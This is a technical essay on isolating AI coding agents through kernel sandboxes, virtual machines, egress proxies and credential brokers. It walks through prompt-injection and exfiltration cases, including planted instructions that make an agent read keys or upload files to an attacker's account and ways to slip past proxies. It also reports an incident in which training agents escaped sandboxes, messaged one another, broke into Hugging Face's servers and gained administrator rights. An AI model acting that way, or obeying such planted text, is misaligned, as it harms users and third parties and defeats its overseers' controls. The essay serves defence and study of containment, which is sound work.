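The first line creates new namespaces, including one for the network, and stops the program from typing into the developer's terminal. The next four lines supply the system's programs and libraries, and the line after those adds a fresh set of special files and an empty temporary directory. The `--bind` line makes the project writable, and `pytest` is the command to run. The program still inherits environment variables unless the caller adds `--clearenv`, so it could read a key stored in one.

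Landlock can express nearly the same policy. The ruleset restricts all the file and network actions that Landlock can control. One rule then allows reading and executing under `/usr`, and another allows reading, writing, creating and deleting under `/home/dev/app`. The tests would also need access to `/tmp` and `/dev/null`. Because no rule allows any port, the kernel refuses all TCP and UDP connections to other machines.

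Suppose the model has found the bug and requests a shell command that changes `dates.py` in the project. Under the Landlock policy, with a seccomp filter as well, the request goes through the kernel as follows:

1. The process makes a system call to open the file for writing.
2. The seccomp filter checks the number. Opening files is a permitted call.
3. The kernel follows the path to the actual file, including any symbolic links on the way.
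4. The kernel compares the process's user ID with the file's permissions. The developer owns the file, so this check passes.
5. Landlock looks for rules on the file and on each directory above it. The rule on `/home/dev/app` allows writing.
6. The kernel returns a file descriptor, a number that the process uses for its writes.

The kernel does not repeat the Landlock check at each write, which is the kind of shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to be suspicious of. As a result, a file that was already open when the process applied its ruleset stays usable, so a harness has to close such files first.

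Suppose the planted paragraph in the bug report leads the model to request `cat /home/dev/.aws/credentials`. The first four steps proceed as before, because opening files is a permitted call and the developer owns the key file. At the fifth step, Landlock finds no rule on the file, on `.aws` or on any directory above it. The kernel returns an error, `cat` prints "Permission denied", and the harness appends that message to the prompt. Under the bubblewrap policy, the request fails earlier, at the third step, with "No such file or directory". A command that tried to send data to the stranger's address would fail because its network namespace has no route out.

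Neither version protects the project itself. A command could delete the source code, or add a line to a build script that the developer later runs outside the sandbox with full rights. The harness has to run outside this sandbox because it needs a network connection to query the model.

### Containers and gVisor

A container combines namespaces, resource limits and usually a seccomp filter with an image, a packaged set of files that includes the programs to run. It still shares the host's kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products on one Linux server. Inside the product that used ordinary containers, the kernel's version string matched the host's. Any published kernel bug that an ordinary program can trigger is therefore also present inside the container unless the host has fixed it.

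Containers also take time to start. *AgentBound* (2025) found that containers added about 150 to 300 ms to the startup time of Model Context Protocol tool servers on macOS, and up to 400 ms on Debian Linux. This delay hardly matters for a server that handles many calls after starting once, but it can add up for an agent that starts a new container for each short command.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. Docker describes how its main component, the Sentry, works. The Sentry intercepts every system call and handles it in user mode, with its own implementation of Linux networking, file systems and memory management. Only when it needs something from the host, such as access to a disk, does it make a heavily filtered call to the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the filter limited the Sentry to 84 system calls. An attacker would normally have to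 take over the Sentry first and then find a flaw in the host that those 84 calls can reach.

But the Sentry has to imitate Linux well enough to run ordinary programs. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three agents, a web browser and Docker inside gVisor sandboxes. They could let a program run as root, the administrator account, because root inside gVisor does not have administrator rights on the host. But a common Docker tool's setup for name lookups did not work with gVisor's network, so they had to assign fixed addresses by hand. *Sandlock* puts gVisor's start-up time at roughly 200 ms and lists slower system calls and incompatibilities with some build tools as drawbacks.

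### Virtual machines and WebAssembly

A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, simulates the disk and network card, and the processor keeps the virtual machine's memory separate. When a command inside the virtual machine makes a system call, the virtual machine's kernel handles it. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out through the monitor or through the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines. Any folder the host shares with the virtual machine also leaves the host exposed.

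A full virtual machine imitates most of a computer. A microVM leaves out most of the devices so that it starts quickly. Firecracker, a microVM that Amazon uses to run customers' code in its cloud, is a common choice for agents. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Firecracker's filter allowed 55 system calls to the host. They also ran the same small Python data script 100 times in each product and traced the calls that reached the host's kernel. Firecracker made 13 different calls, the Sentry 41 and the container 62. These counts measure how much of the host's kernel interface remains exposed, but not whether the code behind it has bugs.

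*Airlock* (2026) measured how much this kind of separation slows down whole tasks, using OpenClaw with its workload in a virtual machine. Mean system time, which leaves out waiting for the model and other remote services, rose by 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task. But the time from request to answer rose by only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because calls to the model took up more than 70% of it. Tool calls that used the network heavily took 39% longer, while those that mostly used the disk did not slow down.

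Besides waiting for the machine to boot, an agent may have to wait for the software packages its code needs. *Readie* (2026) examined records of agent sessions and found that in 30.8% of them the agent imported new packages after its first turn. In those sessions, the last new import came at turn 3.7 on average. An image prepared in advance therefore often lacks a package the agent needs, and downloading that package can take longer than booting the machine.

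WebAssembly is a compact instruction format, originally for web browsers. A runtime, which is an ordinary program on the host, executes the instructions and confines each module to its own block of memory. The module cannot make system calls and can call only the functions that the runtime provides, for example to read one directory. This isolation is hard to rank as weak or strong, because the interface can be very small, but a bug in the runtime exposes whatever the runtime's own process can reach on the host. Programs also have to be compiled for WebAssembly, and a project's usual shell, test runner and package manager mostly are not. Of the 22 sandboxes that Prasakis lists, only one, Capsule, relies on WebAssembly alone.

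The table adds start-up times from Pillar Security, a company that reviewed 14 sandboxes for coding agents.

| Boundary | Host code still within reach | Added or total start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock and seccomp | Kernel, except blocked calls | About 5 ms (*Sandlock*, measured) |
| bubblewrap | Kernel | About 30 ms (*Sandlock*, rough) |
| Container | Kernel, except blocked calls | About 90 ms for Daytona (Pillar Security); 150–400 ms for tool servers (*AgentBound*) |
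| gVisor | The Sentry, then 84 system calls | About 200 ms (*Sandlock*, rough) |
| Firecracker microVM | Monitor, virtualization code, 55 system calls | About 100 ms (*Sandlock*, rough); 150 ms for E2B (Pillar Security) |
| WebAssembly | Runtime and the functions it supplies | No comparable figure |

These figures come from different machines and methods, so small differences mean little. Still, stronger separation is not always slower, since Firecracker starts about as fast as a container. There are better reasons to choose a weaker boundary: a microVM needs hardware support and an image that someone must maintain, and the agent inside it can't use the tools already installed on the developer's machine.

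### Sandlock

*Sandlock* is designed for the short commands that coding agents run on a developer's laptop, sometimes dozens of times a minute. It needs no administrator rights, containers or images. It divides a policy according to when each decision can be made.

Some permissions can be decided before the command starts, such as which directories it may write to. *Sandlock* turns these into Landlock rules and seccomp filters, which the kernel enforces on its own. Other decisions depend on what the program does as it runs, such as which address it tries to connect to. For these, seccomp pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox that decides how to handle it.

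The supervisor has to avoid the race described above, in which another thread changes an argument after the check. For a network connection, it copies the address once, checks the copy and then makes the connection for the program, so the kernel never rereads the program's memory. Landlock still handles file paths. If *Sandlock* cannot decide safely, it denies the call. It also does not run on kernels older than Linux 6.12, where the best-effort approach would continue with weaker protection.

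The harness can also supply a function that tightens the policy while a command runs. For example, installing a library requires network access but running the tests may not, so the function could cut off the network when the test runner starts. A function that recognizes dangerous programs by name is not a security boundary, because hostile code can rename them.

In its developers' tests on one laptop-class processor, *Sandlock* ran a trivial command in about 6 ms, roughly 5 ms more than without a sandbox. Docker took 44 times as long as *Sandlock*. With 50 simultaneous clients, Redis, an in-memory database, handled 75,200 write requests per second under *Sandlock* and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Under Docker, Redis reached about 76% of its unsandboxed speed.

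The Redis result barely measures the slower parts of the design, because the test used the default static rules and the kernel handled most of the work alone. In a separate test where the supervisor had to handle each message, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. That increase is negligible compared with the time a model call takes, but if the supervisor also manages file changes, a similar delay on each file could noticeably slow a build that opens thousands of them.

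When the user wants reversible changes, *Sandlock*'s supervisor redirects writes to a separate directory and looks there first when the program reads a file. After the command ends, the harness can merge the changes into the project, discard them or keep them for inspection. In the running example, the developer could look at the repaired function before it replaced the old one. Only file changes are reversible, so *Sandlock* cannot take back a message that has already left the machine.

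*Sandlock* builds the separately confined stages described earlier as a pipeline. In its example, one stage is allowed to read a private data file and passes its output through a pipe to a second stage, which has no access to the file's directory. If an attacker takes over the second stage, they can use only what comes through the pipe. But *Sandlock* does not check the contents of the pipe, so a compromised first stage can still send misleading or hostile data to the second.

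*Sandlock* passed all ten of its developers' checks of permitted and forbidden actions. The checks tested whether the rules work as written and included no attempts to break out. *Sandlock* excludes kernel bugs from its threat model and recommends a microVM when hostile users share a machine. Its memory and processor limits are also weaker than the kernel's own, because the supervisor enforces them by watching system calls.

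### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic uses a different kind of sandbox for each of its three main agent products.

| Product | Where code runs | Boundary | What the code can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | gVisor container | Temporary files for one session |
| Claude Code | The user's machine | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | The host, within file and network rules |
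| Claude Cowork | The user's machine | Virtual machine | Folders that the user shares |

On claude.ai, code never runs on the user's machine, so the sandbox protects Anthropic's systems and protects its customers from one another. The agent gets no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files.

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only inside the project and blocks the network by default. Because commands inside these limits could run without approval, permission prompts fell by 84%. The default policy is looser than the one above. According to the product's documentation as of May 2026, commands may read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. Unless the developer's cloud key was in one of those directories, a planted instruction could still get the agent to read the key into the prompt, and the network block would have to stop it from going further. Two settings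 restrict reading within the home directory to the project.

Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Built-in file tools go through a separate permission system. Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process in a sandbox or container to put these tools, hooks and tool servers behind the same boundary. Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox if it cannot start, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. An administrator can make this a hard failure instead.

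Claude Cowork is for office work, and Anthropic does not expect its users to judge whether a shell command is safe. It therefore confines the agent with a virtual machine, which does not depend on their judgement. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel and contains only the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder from the host. The user can share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

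Symbolic links, which are files that point to another path, can expose files outside a shared folder. Suppose `notes.txt` in the workspace is a link to the key file in the user's home directory. If software on the host first checks that `notes.txt` is inside the workspace and then follows the link, it opens the key. Anthropic therefore warns that software must resolve links before it checks the path. Landlock avoids the problem because it checks the file that the kernel reaches after following the link. Bubblewrap avoids it too, because the link leads to a path that does not exist inside the sandbox.

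### Where should the agent loop run?

In the first version of Cowork, the harness and its agent loop ran inside the virtual machine with everything else. This helped security because no program outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. Claude Code, by contrast, has a process outside the sandbox that decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can get that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

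When the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, any failure while the machine was starting made the whole product unusable. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude can now respond when the machine fails and help the user find the cause. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still limits the files and connections available to the code the agent runs.

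That assessment is reasonable for shell commands, but the loop now runs on the user's system, which makes the harness part of the trusted computing base. The loop processes text that an attacker may have influenced, and a bug in it could expose the host directly. Previously, the attacker would also have had to escape from the virtual machine. The host's safety also depends on the loop sending every command to the right place.

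Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit there, updates to the machine tended to break them, and some had to work with databases or other programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow. Moving the servers probably matters more for security than moving the loop did, because tool calls to them take effect outside the virtual machine by design.

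### The loss of visibility

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the processes and files on employees' computers for signs of an attack. When Anthropic offered Cowork to companies, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor the agent. It could not because the agent ran in a virtual machine, which appears on the host as a single process, and the software cannot inspect the programs or files inside it.

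To address this, Anthropic currently lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but it acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring. A process sandbox such as bubblewrap has less of this problem, because its processes share the host's kernel and remain visible to software on the host. A company could also install monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but an agent that gained control of the guest's kernel could interfere with it.

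### Other products

Of the 22 sandboxes that Prasakis lists, 12 give the agent a separate kernel and seven share the host's kernel by default. The other three rely on a language runtime or combine approaches.

NVIDIA's *OpenShell* is an open runtime that limits each agent's file and network access at the kernel level. It uses Landlock and seccomp, like *Sandlock*. The limits also cover the agent's child processes and any code it generates. A supervisor outside the agent's workload checks the agent's outgoing requests.

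Docker Sandboxes instead run each coding agent in its own microVM. Docker says performance is identical to running on the host. *Airlock*'s measurements suggest that this will not hold for every kind of work, although most users may not notice the difference while they wait for the model.

Many developers run coding agents without a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used such agents ran them in one. The respondents came mainly from Prasakis's own professional network, a start-up community and a university course, so the true share could be quite different.

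## How are network access and credentials kept out of the agent's hands?

A sandbox can enforce all its file rules and still let data leak. The developer's agent has to read the project to repair it, and the project may be private. If sandboxed commands can also connect to any address, planted text can get the agent to send the source code out. The private project, the planted text and the connection are the lethal trifecta described earlier. Willison (2025) notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that data can leave through something as small as an image that loads from a stranger's server or a link that the user clicks.

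File limits and network limits also depend on each other, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out. An agent can send out any key it can read if it has no network limits, and it can escape the sandbox and gain network access if it has no file limits. The policy for the failing test avoided the problem by cutting off the network completely, but an agent that installs a library or deploys a program needs some access. Egress control limits which outgoing connections an agent can make and what data it can send over them.

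### An egress proxy, step by step

An egress proxy is a program outside the sandbox that handles all outgoing traffic from inside it. Claude Code has one for its shell commands. Anthropic's documentation describes what happens when a sandboxed command, such as one that installs a Python library, tries to reach the internet:

1. The command has no direct route out. On Linux, its network namespace has no connection to the user's network, and on macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Environment variables tell programs where to find the proxy.
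2. The program asks the proxy for a connection to a named host, such as `pypi.org`.
3. The proxy compares the name with its allowlist, the list of permitted domains, which starts out empty. If the name is missing, Claude Code asks the user or refuses, depending on the settings. In bypass mode it lets the connection through unless a stricter setting is on.
4. The proxy looks up the host's address and refuses if the name leads only to a local address. One of these is the metadata service of a cloud machine, which can hand out credentials.
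5. The proxy connects to the host and passes data in both directions.

An administrator can replace this proxy with one that also logs every request. The log is outside the sandbox, so sandboxed code cannot rewrite it, unlike the session transcripts that Li and colleagues tampered with.

The check is hard to avoid because programs have no direct route to the network. Those that ignore the environment variables, including most database drivers and plain `ssh`, fail to connect. The `ping` attack described earlier would also fail, because the proxy looks up a name only after approving it. But the allowlist does not limit Claude Code's built-in web-fetch tool, which, like the file tools, runs outside the sandbox.

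### What the proxy sees in encrypted traffic

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses. To open such a connection, a program first sends the proxy an unencrypted request with the host's name and port. The proxy then opens a tunnel, and the program and the remote server encrypt everything they send through it, so the proxy cannot see which page the program requests, which account it uses or what it uploads.

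A program may also be able to name an allowed site to the proxy and then request a different one inside the tunnel, because many sites share the same hosting infrastructure. Anthropic and Docker both warn that this technique, called domain fronting, can get past their filters.

To see more, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It presents its own certificate to the program, reads the request and then opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. This works only if the authority that signs the proxy's certificates is installed in the sandbox, so that programs there trust them. Lens' *Credential Bindings*, documentation for a tool that manages server clusters, describes creating a separate authority for each sandbox and destroying it when the sandbox exits, so that nobody can use it to intercept other traffic.

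| Step | Encrypted tunnel | Traffic that the proxy decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing by default | Works fully, since it needs no content | Works fully |
| Checking the destination | Sees only the name the program gives | Also sees the site named inside the request |
| Inspecting the request | Sees only its size and timing | Sees the action, path, account details and content |
| Logging | Can record the host, time and amount of data | Can record whole requests and replies |

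Even with decrypted traffic, a proxy can detect only what its rules cover. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a runtime for coding agents. Its proxy searches web addresses and up to 64 KiB of each request body for stored secrets and text in common key formats. Such a search would miss an ordinary paragraph from a confidential plan.

### Data that left through an approved domain

The allowlist for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, included the domain of Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs in order to work. Willison (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the security company PromptArmor showed in January 2026 how an attacker could use this connection to steal files.

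The attack began with a malicious file in the user's workspace that contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its allowlist. The sandbox worked as designed, but it had no rule about whose account received the data.

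Anthropic now considers each allowlist entry a grant of every function that anyone can reach at that domain, though it previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. Cowork needed access to the API's domain to query the model, but that access also allowed file uploads to any account. Similarly, an agent may need access to `github.com` to read a library's code, but that access also lets it publish text.

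The attacker supplied a different key, so hiding the user's key from Claude would not have prevented this. Claude used the attacker's rights to give away the user's data, unlike Hardy's compiler, which misused its own rights.

Anthropic fixed this by checking the account as well as the destination. When a session starts, the virtual machine receives a temporary credential called a session token. A new proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry this token. It rejects the attacker's key and also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere.

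The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell a Cowork request from one sent by any other program. But this means code that took over the virtual machine's kernel could interfere with the proxy.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

In a different kind of leak, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs of an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026. The employee had pasted in a prompt from an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. Anthropic's model-level defences rely on what the user seems to want, and here the user had entered the instructions. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same.

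A proxy that only searched requests for text formatted like a key might have missed that upload, because the prompt told Claude to encode the credentials first. Hiding the credentials file would have prevented the upload, but this isn't an option when the agent needs the key for its task.

Credential brokering lets an agent use a secret without holding it. The secret stays outside the sandbox, and a trusted component, the broker, attaches it to requests that pass the broker's checks. The egress proxy often also serves as the broker. In Claude Code, a user can mask a credential so that sandboxed commands receive only a placeholder, which changes with each session. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value in requests to hosts the user names. A GitHub token, for example, might go only to `api.github.com`.

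Masking requires a proxy that decrypts traffic. If decryption is off, the placeholder reaches the server unchanged and the login fails, but nothing leaks. It is riskier to name no hosts, because the proxy then defaults to substituting the real value in requests to every domain on the allowlist. Claude Code ignores masking rules in a project's own settings files, because otherwise someone who published a malicious project could make the proxy send the user's token to a destination they chose.

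A broker can avoid decrypting traffic if the agent calls a tool outside the sandbox and that tool makes the authenticated request. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this arrangement in a hosted service for long tasks. At first, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection could expose them just by getting Claude to read its own environment. Narrowing what each credential allowed would have relied on an assumption about what Claude couldn't do with a limited credential, and such assumptions become less safe as models improve. Now a proxy outside the sandbox accepts a token linked to the session, fetches the real credential from a vault and calls the outside service. The harness does not hold the credentials either.

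The agent also needs a credential to query its model. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a system for running agents in automated workflows that keeps this credential in a separate container, which adds it to each query. Another container holds the credentials for tool servers, and the agent's container holds no secrets.

Some designs give the sandbox a working credential but limit its rights or lifetime. Cowork's session token has fewer rights than the user's own credentials, which stay in the host's keychain, and revoking the token does not affect those credentials. For connections to server clusters, Lens uses tokens that last 60 seconds, and its proxy requests a new one before each expires. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful, but an automated attack could do a lot of damage in a minute.

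Brokering also helps when some of an agent's tools bypass the proxy. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a gateway for tool calls, compares three remedies. The weakest is a program that checks the agent's settings for overlapping tools. A stronger one puts the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest is a broker, because a tool that bypasses the gateway then has no secret to use. Such a tool could still send out the project's files, so a broker does not replace the restricted network.

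*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 test of a broker made by the researchers' own company, Corvic. Code that contained no credential made an authenticated request to GitHub from inside the sandbox. The researchers did not find the secret in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 places where programs commonly store credentials. They also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, and no credential came back. All 16 checks gave the expected result.

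This was a small functional test rather than an attack. It did not cover redirected requests or attacker-controlled destinations. One connection failed because the broker put the key in a header and the service expected it elsewhere in the request, although no secret leaked.

Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats by likelihood and impact, with a maximum score of 25. In their judgement, the broker reduced the score for secrets pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4. The score for credentials with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15, because the service still accepts any action the credential allows.

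### Deploying the fix with a broker

Suppose the test now passes and the developer asks the agent to deploy the repaired program to Amazon Web Services (AWS). The whole agent runs behind an egress proxy, and the key file is hidden. The developer supplies the two parts of the AWS key, an identifier and a secret, as masked environment variables. The allowlist contains the bug tracker, which the agent may only read, and the AWS host that manages the program.

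A simple swap of placeholder for key would not work here. An AWS request does not contain the secret itself. It carries a signature that the client calculates from the secret and the request's contents. Claude Code's proxy deals with this by signing the request again. Suppose the developer's broker does so too, and also checks the action and path of each request, as Zhao's does. The deployment then works as follows:

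1. The model requests the project's deployment command, which prepares an upload, signs it with the placeholders and sends it to the proxy.
2. The proxy finds the AWS host on the allowlist and decrypts the request.
3. It recognizes the session's placeholder in the request.
4. It checks the action and path. The rule permits updates to this one program.
5. It calculates a new signature with the real key, forwards the request and logs it.

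The stranger's bug report is still in the prompt, and its planted paragraph may lead the model to request a command that reads the key and posts it to an outside address. That command fails because the key file is missing from the sandbox, the environment variables contain only placeholders, and the proxy refuses the address. The model may instead try to delete another program in the developer's account. That request goes to a host on the allowlist, so a rule about hosts alone would let the broker sign it, but the rule about actions and paths blocks it.

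As in the Cowork case, the planted text could also contain the stranger's AWS key and instructions for the agent to upload the source code to the stranger's account. The broker therefore has to refuse any request to this host that lacks the session's placeholder, even if the request is validly signed with someone else's key.

These rules need detail because, as Zhao shows, a GitHub token that works for one company's projects can also publish those projects' code on a public page at the same host. Aegis OS therefore links each secret to a host, a set of actions and a set of paths. It resolves each path to its plain form before checking it, because a path can start in a permitted place and then lead out of it.

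All 80 of Zhao's test attacks succeeded against an unprotected machine and none succeeded against Aegis OS. However, Zhao designed both the attacks and the defence, and an unprotected machine is an easy comparison. Turning off any one component let the attacks it was meant to stop succeed again, which is more informative than that comparison. NVIDIA's OpenShell can similarly allow a read and block a write through the same service, and it supplies the real credential only after its checks pass.

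None of these checks determines whether the uploaded program is safe. Once deployed, it runs outside the sandbox, with whatever network access and data AWS gives it.

### Free text, hosted tools and the proxy itself

Many services have to accept free text. If the developer lets the agent comment on the bug report, the agent can put private information in the comment even though the request has the right host, account, action and path. GitHub has this problem because its agents write issues and comments that anyone can read.

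In GitHub's system, the agent cannot publish changes directly. It places proposed changes in a buffer, and other software filters them after the agent exits. The workflow's author decides which kinds of change to allow and how many, for example no more than three pull requests (proposed code changes). The filters also remove secrets and unwanted web addresses. This makes large or obvious leaks harder, but GitHub does not try to stop covert channels, which hide data in ordinary-looking activity.

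A message can leak data even if it goes only to the user. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could email the user's own inbox without approval. The emails could contain images from outside websites, and an attacker could choose an image address that included stolen information. When the user opened the email, their mail program requested that address. A proxy around the agent would not have seen the request because it came from the mail program.

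Tools hosted by third parties are another gap. A user can inspect a local tool and pin its version, but cannot do either with a remote tool, which its operator can change at any time. The proxy still allows the connection because the host is approved, and it cannot track where the operator sends the data next. Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its own directory and recommends trying others with fake data first. It also prefers to inspect tool results before they reach the model, because after a successful attack the log shows only an authorised call.

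The proxy can also fail. The vulnerability entry *CVE-2025-66479* (INCIBE, 2025) records a flaw in the sandbox software that Claude Code uses. If a policy allowed no domains, the software did not properly enforce the network limits, so the strictest policy could leave the network open. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports a second flaw, in how the proxy read hostnames, that could let traffic reach unapproved hosts. This flaw was present from the sandbox's general release in October 2025 until Anthropic shipped a fix at the end of March 2026.

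Anthropic concludes from its own failures that long-tested components tend to isolate agents more reliably than newly written ones. The virtual machines, gVisor and seccomp held up, but the proxy it wrote itself did not. The older components have been through years of attacks and repairs. A proxy for agents is newer, and it has to interpret hostnames, certificates and requests that hostile code may have written.

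A broker also gathers many secrets in one place. *CB4A* (2026), a draft standard for credential brokers, cites the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway that thousands of companies use to reach AI models and that holds their keys for many providers. Anthropic's deployment guide lists LiteLLM among the proxies that can add credentials to an agent's requests. Dividing the secrets limits the damage. In GitHub's design, an attacker who took over the container with the model's key would not automatically get the tool servers' credentials, which are in another container.

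## How well do these boundaries hold against capable models?

Sandboxes and proxies were designed to withstand hostile code written in advance. An agent can look for flaws from inside the boundary and try something else after each failure. Whether it escapes depends on its tendency to try and its ability to succeed, which need separate evidence. Training, system prompts and classifiers affect the tendency to try, but Anthropic points out that they do not limit what an agent is capable of.

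### How often does a model use a gap?

Developers can measure a model's tendency to cross these boundaries by deliberately weakening a sandbox and counting the scenarios in which the model uses credentials or files from outside it.

The test measures how often a model uses an opening that it should leave alone. Because the testers weakened the sandbox, a low rate is not evidence that the model would fail to get past an intact one. A model that used such openings in 3% of scenarios would cross the boundary about 30 times in a thousand similar situations, although these openings should be less common in ordinary work.

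A model may also behave better when it suspects a test, which would make the measured rate too low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Evidence about models' ability to cross these boundaries came from an accident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when the company was training new models and testing their skill at cyber attack. The models' code ran in sandboxes, virtual computers in the cloud, many of which were supposed to have no internet access and no way for agents to communicate. But the sandboxes could reach a shared service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had tested this arrangement, but the package service had unknown flaws and its own internet connection.

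The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note for other agents in the package service |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet |
| Late May | An internal team notices agents' messages and forbidden internet access |
| July 4–5 | The package service fails under the agents' activity, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
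| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents regain internet access |
| July 11–12 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and spread across several of its clusters |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual credential use starts an investigation at OpenAI |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |

OpenAI opened the incident 40 days after the first internet access, and another two weeks passed before an alert revealed the wider activity. The people leading the response in early July did not know what the agents' messages meant, although another team had seen some of those messages in May. By July 19, agents also had administrator rights on one of OpenAI's research clusters.

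The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Few agents gave up, even when a task seemed impossible.

The incident shows that agents of this kind can cross a boundary that competent people had tested, but not how often they would succeed. Many agents worked at once, with very large reasoning budgets, and shared their discoveries, so a single coding agent on a laptop would probably achieve much less. They also ran with reduced safeguards. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. A rate measured for a model in one harness may therefore differ greatly from its rate in another.

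In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) relays an August 2026 finding that off-the-shelf virtual machines did not contain a model skilled at cyberattacks.

### Is sandboxing sufficient?

People drew opposite conclusions from the summer's events. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), thought that an open-weight model from 2025 with a suitable harness could have done the same in most networks, and that the events should surprise only people who expected sounder sandboxes from OpenAI. If he is right, companies mainly need better infrastructure. Many alignment researchers think that a sufficiently intelligent agent will escape any sandbox, and that developers must therefore build models that will not try to escape.

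The cryptographer Matthew Green tries to settle the dispute in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), and sides with the security engineers about the past. Green thinks AI companies have contained their agents so badly that nobody can tell whether the models or the infrastructure were at fault. Green also doubts that anyone at OpenAI had clear authority to overrule researchers who wanted fewer restrictions.

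Green argues against relying on sandboxes because useful agents need information, and each permitted channel then needs monitoring. Agents produce far too much data for people to read, so other models have to monitor them, and these "wardens" will usually be cheaper and less capable than the agent they guard. Sandboxing therefore still requires trusting a model, which it was supposed to avoid. As a small piece of evidence, Green notes that when the evaluation group METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to review transcripts of the incident, the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

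Agents also follow instructions from other agents too readily, which is a concern even if no agent leaves its sandbox. During the incident, one agent stopped because it doubted an attack on Hugging Face was permitted, then resumed after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Green expects personal agents, which read email and shared documents, will eventually spread a worm this way, each passing the attacker's text to the next.

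The best reply to the warden argument is that the difficulty of watching a channel depends on what the channel allows. An agent repairing the failing test needs only the project, a test runner and a known set of packages. It can work without any connection, so a warden for that sandbox only has to detect whether one exists, which takes a few lines of ordinary code. Rules about hosts, accounts and paths don't need an intelligent warden either. Only free text and open-ended browsing require the judgement that worries Green. Even there, a fallible warden can be useful because it may catch a multi-step attack before the last step succeeds.

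This reply works better for a company running coding agents than for a laboratory training new models. Green quotes an engineer on OpenAI's agent security team, who says that thousands of researchers constantly change the training environments and that any change can undermine the assumptions behind the security controls. The reply also doesn't address the worm, which spreads through messages that the agents are allowed to send. But it implies that designers should remove channels wherever the task permits before they look for a model to monitor the rest.

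### Fewer interfaces and no network

Confined code can attack the software behind every interface it can use. The system call counts given earlier cover only some of these interfaces, which also include shared folders, simulated devices and internal services. For example, many sandboxes could reach the package service, and it stored what they wrote, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could leave messages for each other. The service could also reach the internet, so an agent that took it over could do the same.

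It is safer to copy approved packages into each sandbox before the agent starts and make the copy read-only. The agent then has no live service to attack and nowhere to leave notes. This is less convenient, because agents often need new packages partway through a session. An operator could stop the task, add the package from outside and restart, which is slow but keeps the sandbox closed.

Interfaces can also be active before the boundary is in place. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported flaws in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user had agreed to trust a project. Anthropic fixed these by not reading a project's settings until the user accepts. Any program that loads configuration from a folder supplied by a stranger needs to wait for the user's consent in the same way.

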